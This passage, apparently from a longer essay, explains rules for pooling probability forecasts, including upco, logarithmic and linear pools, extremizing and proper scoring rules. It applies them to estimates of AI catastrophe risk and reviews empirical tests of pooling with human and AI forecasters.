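This rule is called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". On a yes/no question, it treats a forecast of 50% as neutral, so hearing one doesn't change anyone's probability.

Easwaran and colleagues use an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague, who worked it out independently, is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague agrees, whereas Upco would raise it to 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues use the term "synergy" for cases like this, where the new credence lies outside the range of the original ones.

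Upco also gives the same result whatever order someone consults their peers in. Suppose someone at 30% averages with one peer at 50% and another at 80%, one after the other. They end up at 60% if they start with the peer at 50%, and at 52.5% if they start with the peer at 80%. With upco they reach 63% either way, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) extends this to opinions on different but related questions. In its example, a reader is 40% confident that one candidate will win an election, then reads a columnist who is 80% confident. The reader also gives a second candidate, running for another seat, a 75% chance if the first wins and a one-in-three chance otherwise. Another columnist gives the second candidate a 60% chance. After reading each column, the reader combines their own probability for that candidate with the columnist's,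 then updates their probability for the other candidate by Jeffrey conditioning. If the reader combines probabilities with upco, the second candidate ends up at 72% in either order. With averaging, the result is 59% if the reader starts with the column about the first candidate, and 63% if they start with the other.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting certain conditions, upco is the only one that always makes the order irrelevant. The result must depend only on the two probabilities, and swapping them must not change it. Small changes in the probabilities must not make the result jump. If one person is at 50%, a higher answer from the other must raise the result, and two people at 50% must stay there.

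The last condition assumes a neutral baseline of 50%. If two forecasters share a prior of 10%, and separate evidence has raised each of them to 50%, the combined evidence supports 90%. A pooling rule could allow for this by dividing by the odds of a fixed baseline for each question. The order would still not matter, so the theorem gives no reason to think that 50% is the right baseline for AI catastrophe.

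Using plain upco with the wrong baseline can be a serious mistake. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) shows that upco then applies the combined evidence to the product of the two forecasters' prior odds. For the two forecasters who moved from 10% to 25%, the prior odds of 1/9 become 1/81, and upco gives 10% instead of 50%. Multiplying the priors may be reasonable if each reflects some insight that the other forecaster lacks, but not if both are the same well-known base rate.

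### Evidence about the outcome or about its chances

The same paper describes two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and each toss it 20 times in private. One sees 5 heads and the other sees 15. Averaging their probability distributions for the bias gives two peaks, one for a coin that favours tails and one for a coin that favours heads. If we multiply the distributions instead, we get the same distribution as someone who saw 20 heads in 40 tosses, with a single peak at 50%. Multiplying works here because the tosses are independent once the bias is known.

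Upco stops working if the two people report only how likely the next toss is to land heads. Suppose each of them saw 15 heads in 20 tosses. Starting from a uniform prior, each gives heads a probability of 16/22, or 72.7%. The 40 tosses together support 31/42, or 73.8%, but upco gives 87.7%. Each set of tosses is evidence about the coin's bias, and only indirectly about the next toss. The simple average is too low by about one percentage point, and upco is too high by about 14.

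Something similar happens when people have the same evidence but judge it independently. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data. Suppose each is certain that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%. Both therefore say 55%. When they find that they agree, each should become 90% confident in the 60% figure, which raises the probability of rain to 58%. That probability should never exceed 60%, however many equally able colleagues agree with them.

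People who have read the same arguments about AI are in a similar position. Their agreement should make a reader more confident that they have judged the arguments correctly, but it can't justify a probability more extreme than the arguments support.

### When the logarithmic pool gives the Bayesian answer

Averaging the log odds need not lose any information when people start from the same prior, rule nothing out at first and learn only true facts, which is the setting in which Baccelli and Stewart defend exact zeros. They prove that the logarithmic pool then matches the Bayesian answer if everyone knows which facts each person might have learned and reports their probabilities for all the possible worlds.

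If forecasters start with the same probabilities and learn only facts that rule out worlds, they still agree on the relative probabilities of the worlds that nobody has ruled out. Geometric averaging preserves those relative probabilities and gives zero probability to every world that someone has ruled out. The result is the same for any positive weights that add up to 1, even if the best-informed person has the smallest weight. The linear pool matches the Bayesian answer only if everyone has learned the same fact.

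This is compatible with Dietrich and List's theorem, which covers evidence that changes the odds without ruling anything out. We can treat such evidence as ruling out worlds if we include the evidence itself in each world's description. But the forecasters must then report probabilities for all these detailed worlds, and a single p(doom) omits nearly all of that information.

An extension of one of Baccelli and Stewart's examples shows how much a single figure can hide. Four scenarios are equally likely at first, and a catastrophe happens in scenarios 1 and 3, so the prior is 50%. One forecaster learns that scenario 4 is false, and reports 67%. Another reports 50%, which could be for any of these reasons:

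| What the second forecaster has learned | Their probability of catastrophe | Probability given both forecasters' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| Scenario 1 or 2 is true | 50% | 50% |
| Scenario 1 or 4 is true | 50% | 100% |

The prior and both reports are the same in every row, so no formula that uses only those three numbers can give the right answer in all three cases.

### Extremizing

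Most groups share some of their evidence but not all of it. Dietrich and List point out that neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool is then justified, and that the correct rule depends on who knows what. Extremizing is a rougher correction that moves the pool further from a baseline, which stands for the forecasters' common prior:

extremized log odds = baseline log odds + d × (average log odds − baseline log odds)

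A factor of d = 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and d = n gives the multiplicative pool with its correction for the prior. Values in between allow for partly shared evidence. Suppose a fraction s of the average forecaster's movement from the baseline, in log odds, comes from evidence that everyone has, and the rest comes from separate evidence. The shared part should count once and the separate part n times, so the right factor is

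d = s + n(1 − s)

With five forecasters who share half their evidence in this sense, d is 3. Easwaran and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for five peers whose opinions overlap enough to count as three independent opinions. They raise each opinion to the power of 3/5, which amounts to extremizing from 50% by a factor of 3.

Usually nobody knows s. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor that doesn't require it:

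d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed averaging the experts' estimates and then multiplying the average's distance from the shared prior by a factor that depends on the number of experts. The factor is 1 for a single forecaster, about 1.53 for five, and approaches √3, or 1.73, for large groups. They imagined an adversary who distributes information among the experts to make the pooled estimate as bad as possible. The adversary is limited by diminishing returns, so an extra expert adds less to a well-informed group than to a poorly informed one. Among methods of this form, their factor has the best worst-case performance. The theorem applies to the squared error of estimates of a quantity. Jaime Sevilla applied the factor to the log odds of events, which goes beyond what the theorem proves, although it has done well on past forecasting questions.

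The logarithmic pool of the invented panel of five is 6.1%. Extremizing changes it as follows:

| Assumption about the evidence | Factor | Baseline of 50% | Baseline of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 1.53 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Half shared | 3 | 0.03% | 73% |
| All separate | 5 | 0.0001% | 99% |

The table uses the same five answers throughout. Extremizing lowers the pooled probability if the baseline is above 6.1% and raises it if the baseline is below that. If all the evidence is separate, changing the baseline from 10% to 2% raises the pooled probability from 0.8% to 87%.

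The extreme results depend on each forecaster having very strong evidence that nobody else has:

| Forecaster's answer | Likelihood ratio needed from 50% | Likelihood ratio needed from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 1/10 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 1 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 891 |

A reader who accepts the figure of 99% must believe that the most pessimistic forecaster found evidence that would be almost 900 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as it would be otherwise, and that the other four know none of it. More plausibly, this forecaster started from a higher prior or gave more weight to arguments that the others also know. In either case, multiplying the answers would be a mistake.

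### How much evidence do AI forecasters share?

Two people hardly ever learn exactly the same thing. In Dietrich's example, Anne and Peter both see a car arrive, but from slightly different angles. The difference matters for pooling only if Peter's view adds something to Anne's. If it doesn't, the car's arrival should count once, however many people saw it.

Much of the case for and against an AI catastrophe is public, including arguments like Carlsmith's and published AI research. When forecasters share this material, their combined estimate should count it only once. But an engineer may have seen unpublished experiments, and an economist may know how quickly businesses adopted earlier technologies. A panel like LEAP includes both kinds of expert, so its members together probably know more than any one of them.

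Estimates of p(doom) are public, so double counting is likely. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three people with independent evidence hold probabilities of 80%, 60% and 60%, and upco combines these into 90%. If the two at 60% have already heard each other's views and moved to 69%, the first person gets 95% by applying upco to their new figures, because this counts each of those two opinions twice.

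In a large survey, even a little separate evidence would matter. One of AI Impacts' extinction questions had 1,321 respondents. For that many people, the formula s + n(1 − s) gives a factor of 14 if just 1% of the average movement comes from separate evidence. Suppose their logarithmic pool were 5%. Multiplying the movement by 14 would lower the estimate to 0.0003% if the baseline were 10%, but raise it to more than 99.99% if the baseline were 2%. Neither figure is credible, because the model assumes that the separate findings are fully independent and that respondents interpret them without error. But the calculation shows how little we can infer from an average of 5% about the total evidence behind it.

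To estimate that total, a survey would have to ask respondents what probability they started from, which evidence changed their minds, and by how much. An analyst could then count shared evidence once and add the evidence that only some respondents have. A list of p(doom) answers contains none of this information, so no formula can recover it.

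## Is an average guaranteed to be more accurate?

The mean of a list of p(doom) answers will be more accurate than the average forecaster, whether or not a catastrophe happens, unless everybody gives the same answer. Proving this doesn't require knowing the evidence behind the answers. The result is easy to misread, because "the average forecaster" doesn't mean a typical forecaster, and accuracy can be measured in more than one way.

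### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score and the log score are the best-known measures of forecast error. Both are written here as penalties, so lower is better. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln p if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Their log scores in the same two cases are 0.22 and 1.61. The two measures differ most near 0% and 100%. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% has a Brier score only 0.018 higher than one who said 1%, but a log score 2.3 higher.

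Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence is c and they report x. Their expected Brier score is

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

which is lowest when x = c. A little calculus gives the same result for the log score. The plain distance between p and y is not proper, because anyone with a credence below 50% would expect the smallest error from reporting zero.

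### The average, typical and best forecaster

Let m be the mean of the forecasts. Forecaster i's error is pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y), and squaring it gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

If we average this over all the forecasters, the middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always average zero. Rearranging the rest gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

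Elkin and Pettigrew call this the diversity prediction theorem and trace it to Galton in 1907 and Page in 2007. On the invented panel of five, whose mean is 23.2%, it works out as follows:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average Brier score | 0.1705 | 0.7061 |
| Variance of their answers | 0.1166 | 0.1166 |
| Brier score of the mean | 0.0539 | 0.5895 |

In both cases, the mean's Brier score is 0.117 better than the members' average score. A journalist can therefore expect a better score from printing the mean than from printing the estimate of one of the five members chosen at random.

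But if no catastrophe happens, four of the five forecasters score better than the mean. Even the one at 20% scores 0.040, and the one at 5% scores 0.0025. The forecasters' average score is poor only because the one at 90% scores 0.81. If a catastrophe does happen, the mean scores better than those four and worse than the forecaster at 90%.

On a single yes/no question, the mean can't be more accurate than the best forecaster, because the right answer is 0 or 1 and someone is always at least as close to it as the mean. Over several questions, the mean can be more accurate than every forecaster. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them 90% and 30% while another gave them 30% and 90%. Each forecaster has a total Brier score of 0.50, but the mean forecast of 60% for both events has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.32.

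The alternative to averaging is to find the person who knows most and ignore everyone else. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) credits Socrates with perhaps the earliest defence of this approach. On the AI panel, the best forecaster will turn out to be either the one who said 0.1% or the one who said 90%, and we can't tell which without knowing whether a catastrophe is coming.

### Where the gain comes from

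Averaging often helps because errors cancel. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their mean is closer to the truth than their guesses are on average. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls this "bracketing". Forecasts of a yes/no event never bracket the truth, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and no probability can be below 0 or above 1. If we measure error as distance from the outcome, the error of the panel's mean therefore equals the average error of its members.

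The whole gain of 0.117 therefore comes from squaring the errors, which penalizes one large error more than several small ones. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, objected that averaging reduces squared error only because the penalty is convex (it rises ever more steeply with the error). Under a concave penalty, such as the square root of the error, the panel's mean would receive a penalty of 0.48 if no catastrophe happened, while the members' average penalty would be 0.35. Squaring is still a better choice than plain distance or its square root, which both encourage people to misreport what they believe.

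The theorem doesn't show that disagreement improves a panel. Removing the forecaster at 90% cuts the gain from averaging from 0.117 to 0.006. But if no catastrophe happens, it also improves the mean's Brier score from 0.054 to 0.004, because the remaining members are much more accurate on average. An unusual forecaster is most valuable when they are about as accurate as the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this with AI forecasters of similar skill. The hardest one to replace ranked third on its own but made unusual predictions.

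Elkin and Pettigrew also prove that, for estimates of quantities such as a vegetable's weight, only the equally weighted mean is guaranteed a squared error no larger than the members' average. For a yes/no question, a range of answers has this guarantee, because the truth can take only two values. For the AI panel, any answer between 16.0% and 41.3% would have a better Brier score than the members' average, whether or not a catastrophe happened. The median of 5% and the logarithmic pool of 6.1% fall below this range and would score worse than the members' average if a catastrophe happened.

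They also describe a difficulty for a reader with no prior opinion, who would adopt the answer of any one expert but average the answers of two. Suppose the first expert says 10%, so the reader believes 10%. A coherent reader can't expect their credence to rise or fall on average when they hear the second expert, so they must expect that expert's answer to average 10% too. The same reasoning applies if they hear the second expert first. Both conditions can hold only if the reader is certain that the experts will agree. The model of one reliable expert avoids this problem, because a reader who has heard only one expert can't be sure that expert is the reliable one.

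### Each score has its own average

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, ask which forecast guarantees the largest improvement over choosing an expert at random. The answer depends on the score. For a yes/no question, their method starts with the difference between a forecast's penalty if the event doesn't happen and its penalty if it does:

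Brier: p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

log: −ln(1 − p) + ln p = ln(p/(1 − p))

We average these differences over the experts and find the probability whose difference equals that average. For the Brier score, the result is the linear pool. For the log score, the differences are log odds, so the result is the logarithmic pool.

When the pool matches the average difference, it improves on a random expert by the same amount in both outcomes. Every other forecast scores worse than the pool in at least one outcome. Otherwise, somebody whose credence equalled the pool would expect to gain by reporting that other forecast instead, which a proper score rules out. Any other forecast therefore guarantees a smaller improvement over a random expert.

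The following table shows how much each of the panel's three averages improves on the members' average score:

| | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (23.2%) | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.253 | 1.785 |
| Logarithmic pool (6.1%) | 0.167 | −0.175 | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Median (5%) | 0.168 | −0.196 | 0.466 | 0.249 |

The mean never does worse than the average member on the Brier score or the log score. The logarithmic pool has the best guarantee on the log score, but it can do worse than the average member on the Brier score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the diversity theorem by using a different average and a different measure of disagreement for each score.

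A larger guaranteed improvement doesn't mean a better forecast. Suppose the forecaster at 0.1% changes their answer to one in a billion. The logarithmic pool's guaranteed improvement on the log score rises from 0.454 to 0.513. But the pooled probability drops to 0.4%, and the pool's penalty if a catastrophe happens almost doubles, from 2.8 to 5.5. The guaranteed improvement grows only because the average member's penalty rises even more.

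### What the members expect

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, defends linear pooling by asking what the members themselves expect. The argument has three premises:

1. The value of a group's credences lies in their accuracy, measured by a continuous proper score and added up over all the claims they cover.
2. If every member expects one set of credences to be more accurate than another, the less accurate set can't be the group's.
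3. If a group's credences are not a linear pool of its members', there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. If they are a linear pool, no alternative looks at least as good to every member.

It follows that a group's credences must be a linear pool, with some set of weights.

The third premise is a theorem, and we can picture its proof for the Brier score. A member with credence c expects a report of x to score (x − c)² worse than a report of c, so they prefer group credences closer to their own. With several outcomes, as with Mongin's theorem, each member's credences are a point, and the possible linear pools fill the space between these points. If the group's credences are outside that space, moving them to the nearest point in it brings them closer to every member's, while any move from a point inside takes them further from at least one member's.

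The earlier pair of forecasters agree on the risk of catastrophe but not on which kind to expect. Their linear pool gives each kind a probability of 5%, and their logarithmic pool gives each 3.1%. Both forecasters expect the linear pool to have the better Brier score and the better log score. They expect its log penalty to be 0.037 higher than that of their own credences, compared with 0.047 higher for the logarithmic pool.

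For a single yes/no question, the argument is much weaker. The linear pools of the AI panel include every figure from 0.1% to 90%, because the weights can be anything. For example, a weight of 93.3% on the lowest forecaster and 6.7% on the highest gives 6.1%. Pettigrew doesn't say how to choose the weights or require them to have a natural interpretation, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the equally weighted mean of 23.2% to the logarithmic pool of 6.1% or the median of 5%.

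The second premise covers only unanimous comparisons of expected accuracy. Pettigrew admits that a group need not respect everything its members agree on. If three climate scientists give a claim probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50%, they all deny that its probability is 21%, but 21% is still an acceptable group credence. Even unanimous comparisons of expected accuracy can be mistaken when people hold separate evidence. In Pettigrew's example, two historians have each found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other has found the second document, so both expect a low credence in the theory to be more accurate than a high one, although together they have the proof. Pettigrew defends linear pooling as a summary of the members' opinions, not of what they could know by talking to each other.

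Philosophers have also questioned the emphasis on accuracy and proper scores. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that if accuracy is all that matters, proper scores are not the only legitimate way to measure it. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, accepts accuracy as the aim but concludes that groups should, where possible, combine the statistical models behind their members' credences. That would be hard for p(doom) because many respondents have no such model.

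### Moss on compromise

In 2011 Sarah Moss proposed a method of compromise that does favour the equally weighted mean. Each member works out the penalty they expect for every possible group credence. The group then averages these expected penalties and chooses the credence with the lowest average.

If everyone uses the same proper score, the result is a linear pool. For a yes/no question, the equally weighted average of the members' expected penalties for a report x is

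m × (penalty for x if the event happens) + (1 − m) × (penalty for x if it doesn't)

where m is the mean of their probabilities. This is also the expected penalty for somebody whose credence is m, and a proper score makes m that person's best report. The AI panel's compromise is therefore 23.2% on the Brier score, the log score or any other proper score.

Pettigrew objects that Moss's argument assumes its conclusion, because averaging the expected penalties is itself linear pooling. The objection is right, because if the group instead calculated its expected penalty from the logarithmic pool's 6.1%, the same reasoning would lead to 6.1%.

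Moss also allows members to use different scores. The compromise may then differ from the mean, even between equals. For example, if someone at 10% uses the Brier score and someone at 50% uses the log score, both as defined above, the compromise is about 37%, rather than the mean of 30%. *Epistemic Value and Epistemic Compromise* (2013), a reply to Moss, discusses this departure from the mean.

Choosing the log score doesn't settle which pool to use, because Moss's method then gives the mean, whereas Neyman and Roughgarden's gives the logarithmic pool. Moss looks for the group credence that the members expect to be least inaccurate. Neyman and Roughgarden look for the probability that, if it were correct, would make the members' own forecasts least inaccurate on average. The two methods therefore measure the distance between the pool and the forecasts in opposite directions. They give the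 same pool under the Brier score because squared distance is the same in both directions, but under the log score the distance depends on the direction.

### Why a score can't choose the credence

Philosophers don't agree on a single score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes some arguments that single out the Brier score and others that allow a family of proper scores. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a value judgement about which differences between probabilities matter, and suggest applying the same judgement to pooling.

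We can make this judgement concrete with precautions, which are worth buying only if the risk is high enough to justify their price. The Brier score weights precautions equally at every price, from almost nothing to the full loss, while the log score gives more weight to the cheapest and the most expensive. A government choosing among cheap precautions against an enormous loss has reason to care whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, and so to prefer the log score.

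But caring about that difference is not evidence about which figure is right. A reader who accepts the model in which one expert is reliable, and gives each expert equal weight, should report the mean of 23.2% even if the log score will be used to judge their forecast. In the earlier group, whose members misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in either direction, the logarithmic pool matches the true risk, so it has the better expected Brier score.

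Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, treat these issues separately. They first work out which rule gives the correct probability when we know how the forecasts were produced, then use scores to measure how much worse a different rule performs.

The guarantees also don't establish whether 23.2% or 6.1% is the better forecast for the panel, and a reader already needs an opinion about the risk to choose between them. On the Brier score, a reader should expect 23.2% to do better if they think the risk is above 14.7%, and 6.1% to do better if they think it is below that. On the log score, the dividing line is 13.1%.

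For some survey questions, nobody will ever calculate a score. The AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment at any time has no deadline, so the answer can never be established as "no". If a question asks about extinction by a deadline, forecasts can be scored only if people survive. A forecaster with credence c who reports x then has an expected Brier penalty of (1 − c)x², which is lowest at x = 0. The forecaster would therefore do best to answer zero whatever they believed, so a proper score is no longer proper when only one outcome can be scored.

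If a catastrophe would leave survivors, forecasts of it could be scored whether or not it happened. But the mean's advantage of 0.117 over a random member of the panel follows from the five answers alone, so it would be the same with either outcome. Scoring would show which forecasters were closest, but a single event is weak evidence of who had judged the risk well.

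## Which pooling rule has predicted best?

Researchers can compare pooling rules by applying them to old forecasts and scoring the results against what happened. In tests on human forecasters, averaging log odds has mostly predicted better than averaging probabilities. In the newest tests, which use AI forecasters, averaging log odds has no clear advantage. Learning from past forecasts makes more difference in these tests than the choice of average.

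### Tests on AI forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events and scores forecasts as the answers arrive. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 yes/no questions that every member had answered. In each group, they set aside the most accurate forecaster and pooled every possible pair of the others, which made 1,121 pairs in total. The table gives the share of pairs that reached each standard:

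| Rule | Matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Came within 5% of the best forecaster's Brier score | Matched or beat both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Mean of log odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Probabilities with learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log odds with learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

The two equally weighted rules differ by at most about four percentage points, and neither leads in every column. Learning the weights made a much bigger difference, especially for probabilities.

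The learned weights did not have to add up to 1. If two forecasters both say 50%, weights of 0.4 each give a pooled probability of 40%, so the rule can correct forecasters who say "yes" too readily. The log-odds version can't lower this estimate, because a 50% forecast has log odds of zero and the pool stays at 50% whatever the weights. That may be why it gained less, although a control experiment by Peng and colleagues found that correcting each forecaster separately does not generally explain the gains. Peng and colleagues also learned the weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half, which is easier than learning from past questions and predicting future ones.

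In the harder test, Douven (2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*) had fifteen AI models estimate probabilities for 94 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, all with answers that became known after the models' training data ended. The mean of the estimates had a Brier score of 0.313 (lower is better), the median had 0.343, and averaging log odds did worse than either. All three did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

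These models were often confident and wrong. A rule that stays close to 50% reduces the penalty for such errors, which is probably why the mean did best of the three. A logistic regression that learned its weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. It gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the pooled probability. Douven also found a formula that uses two of the models and scores 0.243. It can only give answers between 27% and 73%, so staying close to 50% may explain much of its success too.

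Adding more forecasters does not always improve a pooled forecast. In a spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting website Metaculus took the median of AI bots' forecasts and compared it with professional forecasters' answers. Teams of the best two to ten bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, but a team of all 173 did clearly worse than the small teams.

### Tests on human forecasters

The best-known evidence for averaging log odds is a 2014 study in which Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled about 1,300 people's answers to 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging the log odds gave better Brier scores than the mean or the median, and extremizing the average improved the scores further. David Seaver's 1978 experiment, with 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions, found little difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds. But the answers lay between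 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually agree closely.

After Sevilla recommended averaging log odds in 2021, a commenter tested the advice on 847 Metaculus questions with known answers. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The commenter pooled the forecasts both with equal weights and with extra weight on recent ones:

| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts favoured | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts favoured | Log score, equal weights |
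|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.131 | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Averaging log odds beat the median and the mean of probabilities on both scores, but only by a little. Switching from the mean of probabilities to the mean of log odds improved the Brier score by 0.006 to 0.008, while giving recent forecasts more weight improved it by 0.013 to 0.016 for these three rules. With that weighting, even the mean of probabilities beat every rule that used equal weights.

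The median predicted better than the mean here, as it generally did in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used thirty human forecasts per question. The paper attributes this to outliers affecting the median less. The mean did better with Douven's AI models, so neither rule is reliably better.

### Why extremizing doesn't always help

On the Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and made the log score worse. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the average forecast is 90%. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 moves it further from 50%, to 99.6%. If the event then doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.99, but the log penalty rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

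A smaller factor did better in Sevilla's later test on 899 Metaculus questions, which again favoured recent forecasts. A factor of 1.55 improved the Brier score of the average of log odds from 0.116 to 0.111 and its log score from 0.370 to 0.350. But Sevilla had chosen that factor because it worked well on those same questions.

A factor chosen in this way can't look worse than no extremizing, because a factor of 1, which changes nothing, is one of the options. Suppose a well-calibrated group gives 80% to each of ten events, and by luck nine of them happen. Someone choosing a factor afterwards would pick about 1.6, which turns 80% into 90% and improves the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09. If eight of the next ten events happen, as the group expects, the same factor worsens the score from 0.16 to 0.17.

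The commenter therefore chose the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and used it for later ones. Over about 200 recent questions, this performed almost identically to the median or the plain average of log odds. One reason may be that the forecasters' confidence had changed. By Metaculus's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards, so a factor that suited the earlier forecasts would have been too large for the later ones.

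The right extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share and how much they exaggerate. Two forecasters with entirely separate evidence would normally need a factor of 2, but according to the formulas Tammet and colleagues derived, they need no extremizing if both state log odds twice as large as their evidence supports.

Underconfidence also explains much of the apparent advantage of averaging log odds. This method usually gives a more extreme estimate than averaging probabilities, which helps when forecasters are too cautious. When Sevilla extremized both averages, using the best factor for each, the gap between their log scores shrank from 0.022 to 0.005.

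Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor from theory, so it was not fitted after the outcomes were known. With a baseline of 50%, it scored 0.111 and 0.351, almost the same as Sevilla's fitted factor. With a baseline of 36%, the share of questions whose answer was "yes", its scores improved to 0.106 and 0.340. Nobody could have known that exact share in advance, though Sevilla found that it had been fairly stable over time.

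In the test on 847 questions, the best simple method was the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling. This method lowers every forecast a little, which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". When Sevilla later repeated the test, averaging log odds did at least as well.

### Do the results apply to AI catastrophe?

The questions in these tests have much shorter deadlines than p(doom) questions. Peng and colleagues used forecasts from July 2024 onwards and answers known by September 2026, so no forecast covered much more than two years. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight questions where forecasts made five years before the answer could be scored.

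The tests also don't measure the main weakness of averaging log odds, which is that one extremely low answer can pull the average far down. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, so nobody could answer one in a billion. Peng and colleagues allowed answers of zero, but whenever one forecaster said 0% and nobody said 100%, they set the pooled probability to zero under every rule, including the mean. Neither test shows how the rules would compare on the tournament answers about AI extinction, which include zeros and differ by many orders of magnitude.

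Even a very large test would be unlikely to show which rule predicts better for such small probabilities. Suppose one rule gives each of 847 unrelated disasters a probability of one in 10,000, and another gives each one in a million. Whichever is right, probably none of the disasters will happen. The two rules' Brier scores would then differ by about 0.00000001, compared with the difference of 0.006 between the averages on Metaculus.

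Forecasts about AI progress are closer in subject to AI risk. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But it did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed current trends would continue.

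The median did well against individuals partly because their errors differed, but averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so any average of the two figures is below 9%. Extremizing, which pushes a forecast further from 50%, makes it worse here. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, for example, turns 8.6% into 2.8%.

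Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate the danger, but they could still be right about safety. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk.

Metaculus's record on AI questions is also hard to interpret. In March 2023, its community forecasts on AI had a Brier score of 0.237, little better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus's own algorithm, which used forecasters' past performance and extremized the result, scored 0.168. Metaculus replied that both methods clearly beat naive baselines across all its AI questions, and that the description "near chance" relied on a small subset of them or a questionable assumption.

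*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring forecasts of intermediate milestones, because nobody can yet check forecasts of artificial general intelligence itself. This would give researchers more AI questions for comparing pooling rules, but the rule that best predicts benchmark results may not be the one that best predicts a catastrophe.

The baseline is harder to transfer to AI risk than the rule. Forecasters can use hundreds of past Metaculus questions to calculate how often the answer is "yes", but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The good record of Neyman and Roughgarden's factor on Metaculus therefore doesn't help a reader choose a baseline for AI, even though moving the baseline from 50% to 1% raised the invented panel's result tenfold.

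### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasting when nobody will learn the answer in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good track records into separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, their best guess at its median should be their own best estimate of the answer.

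The incentive can fail. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they would also win if they all answered zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues argue that answering zero stops being a winning strategy if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and everyone expects anyone else who does it to reach the same conclusion.

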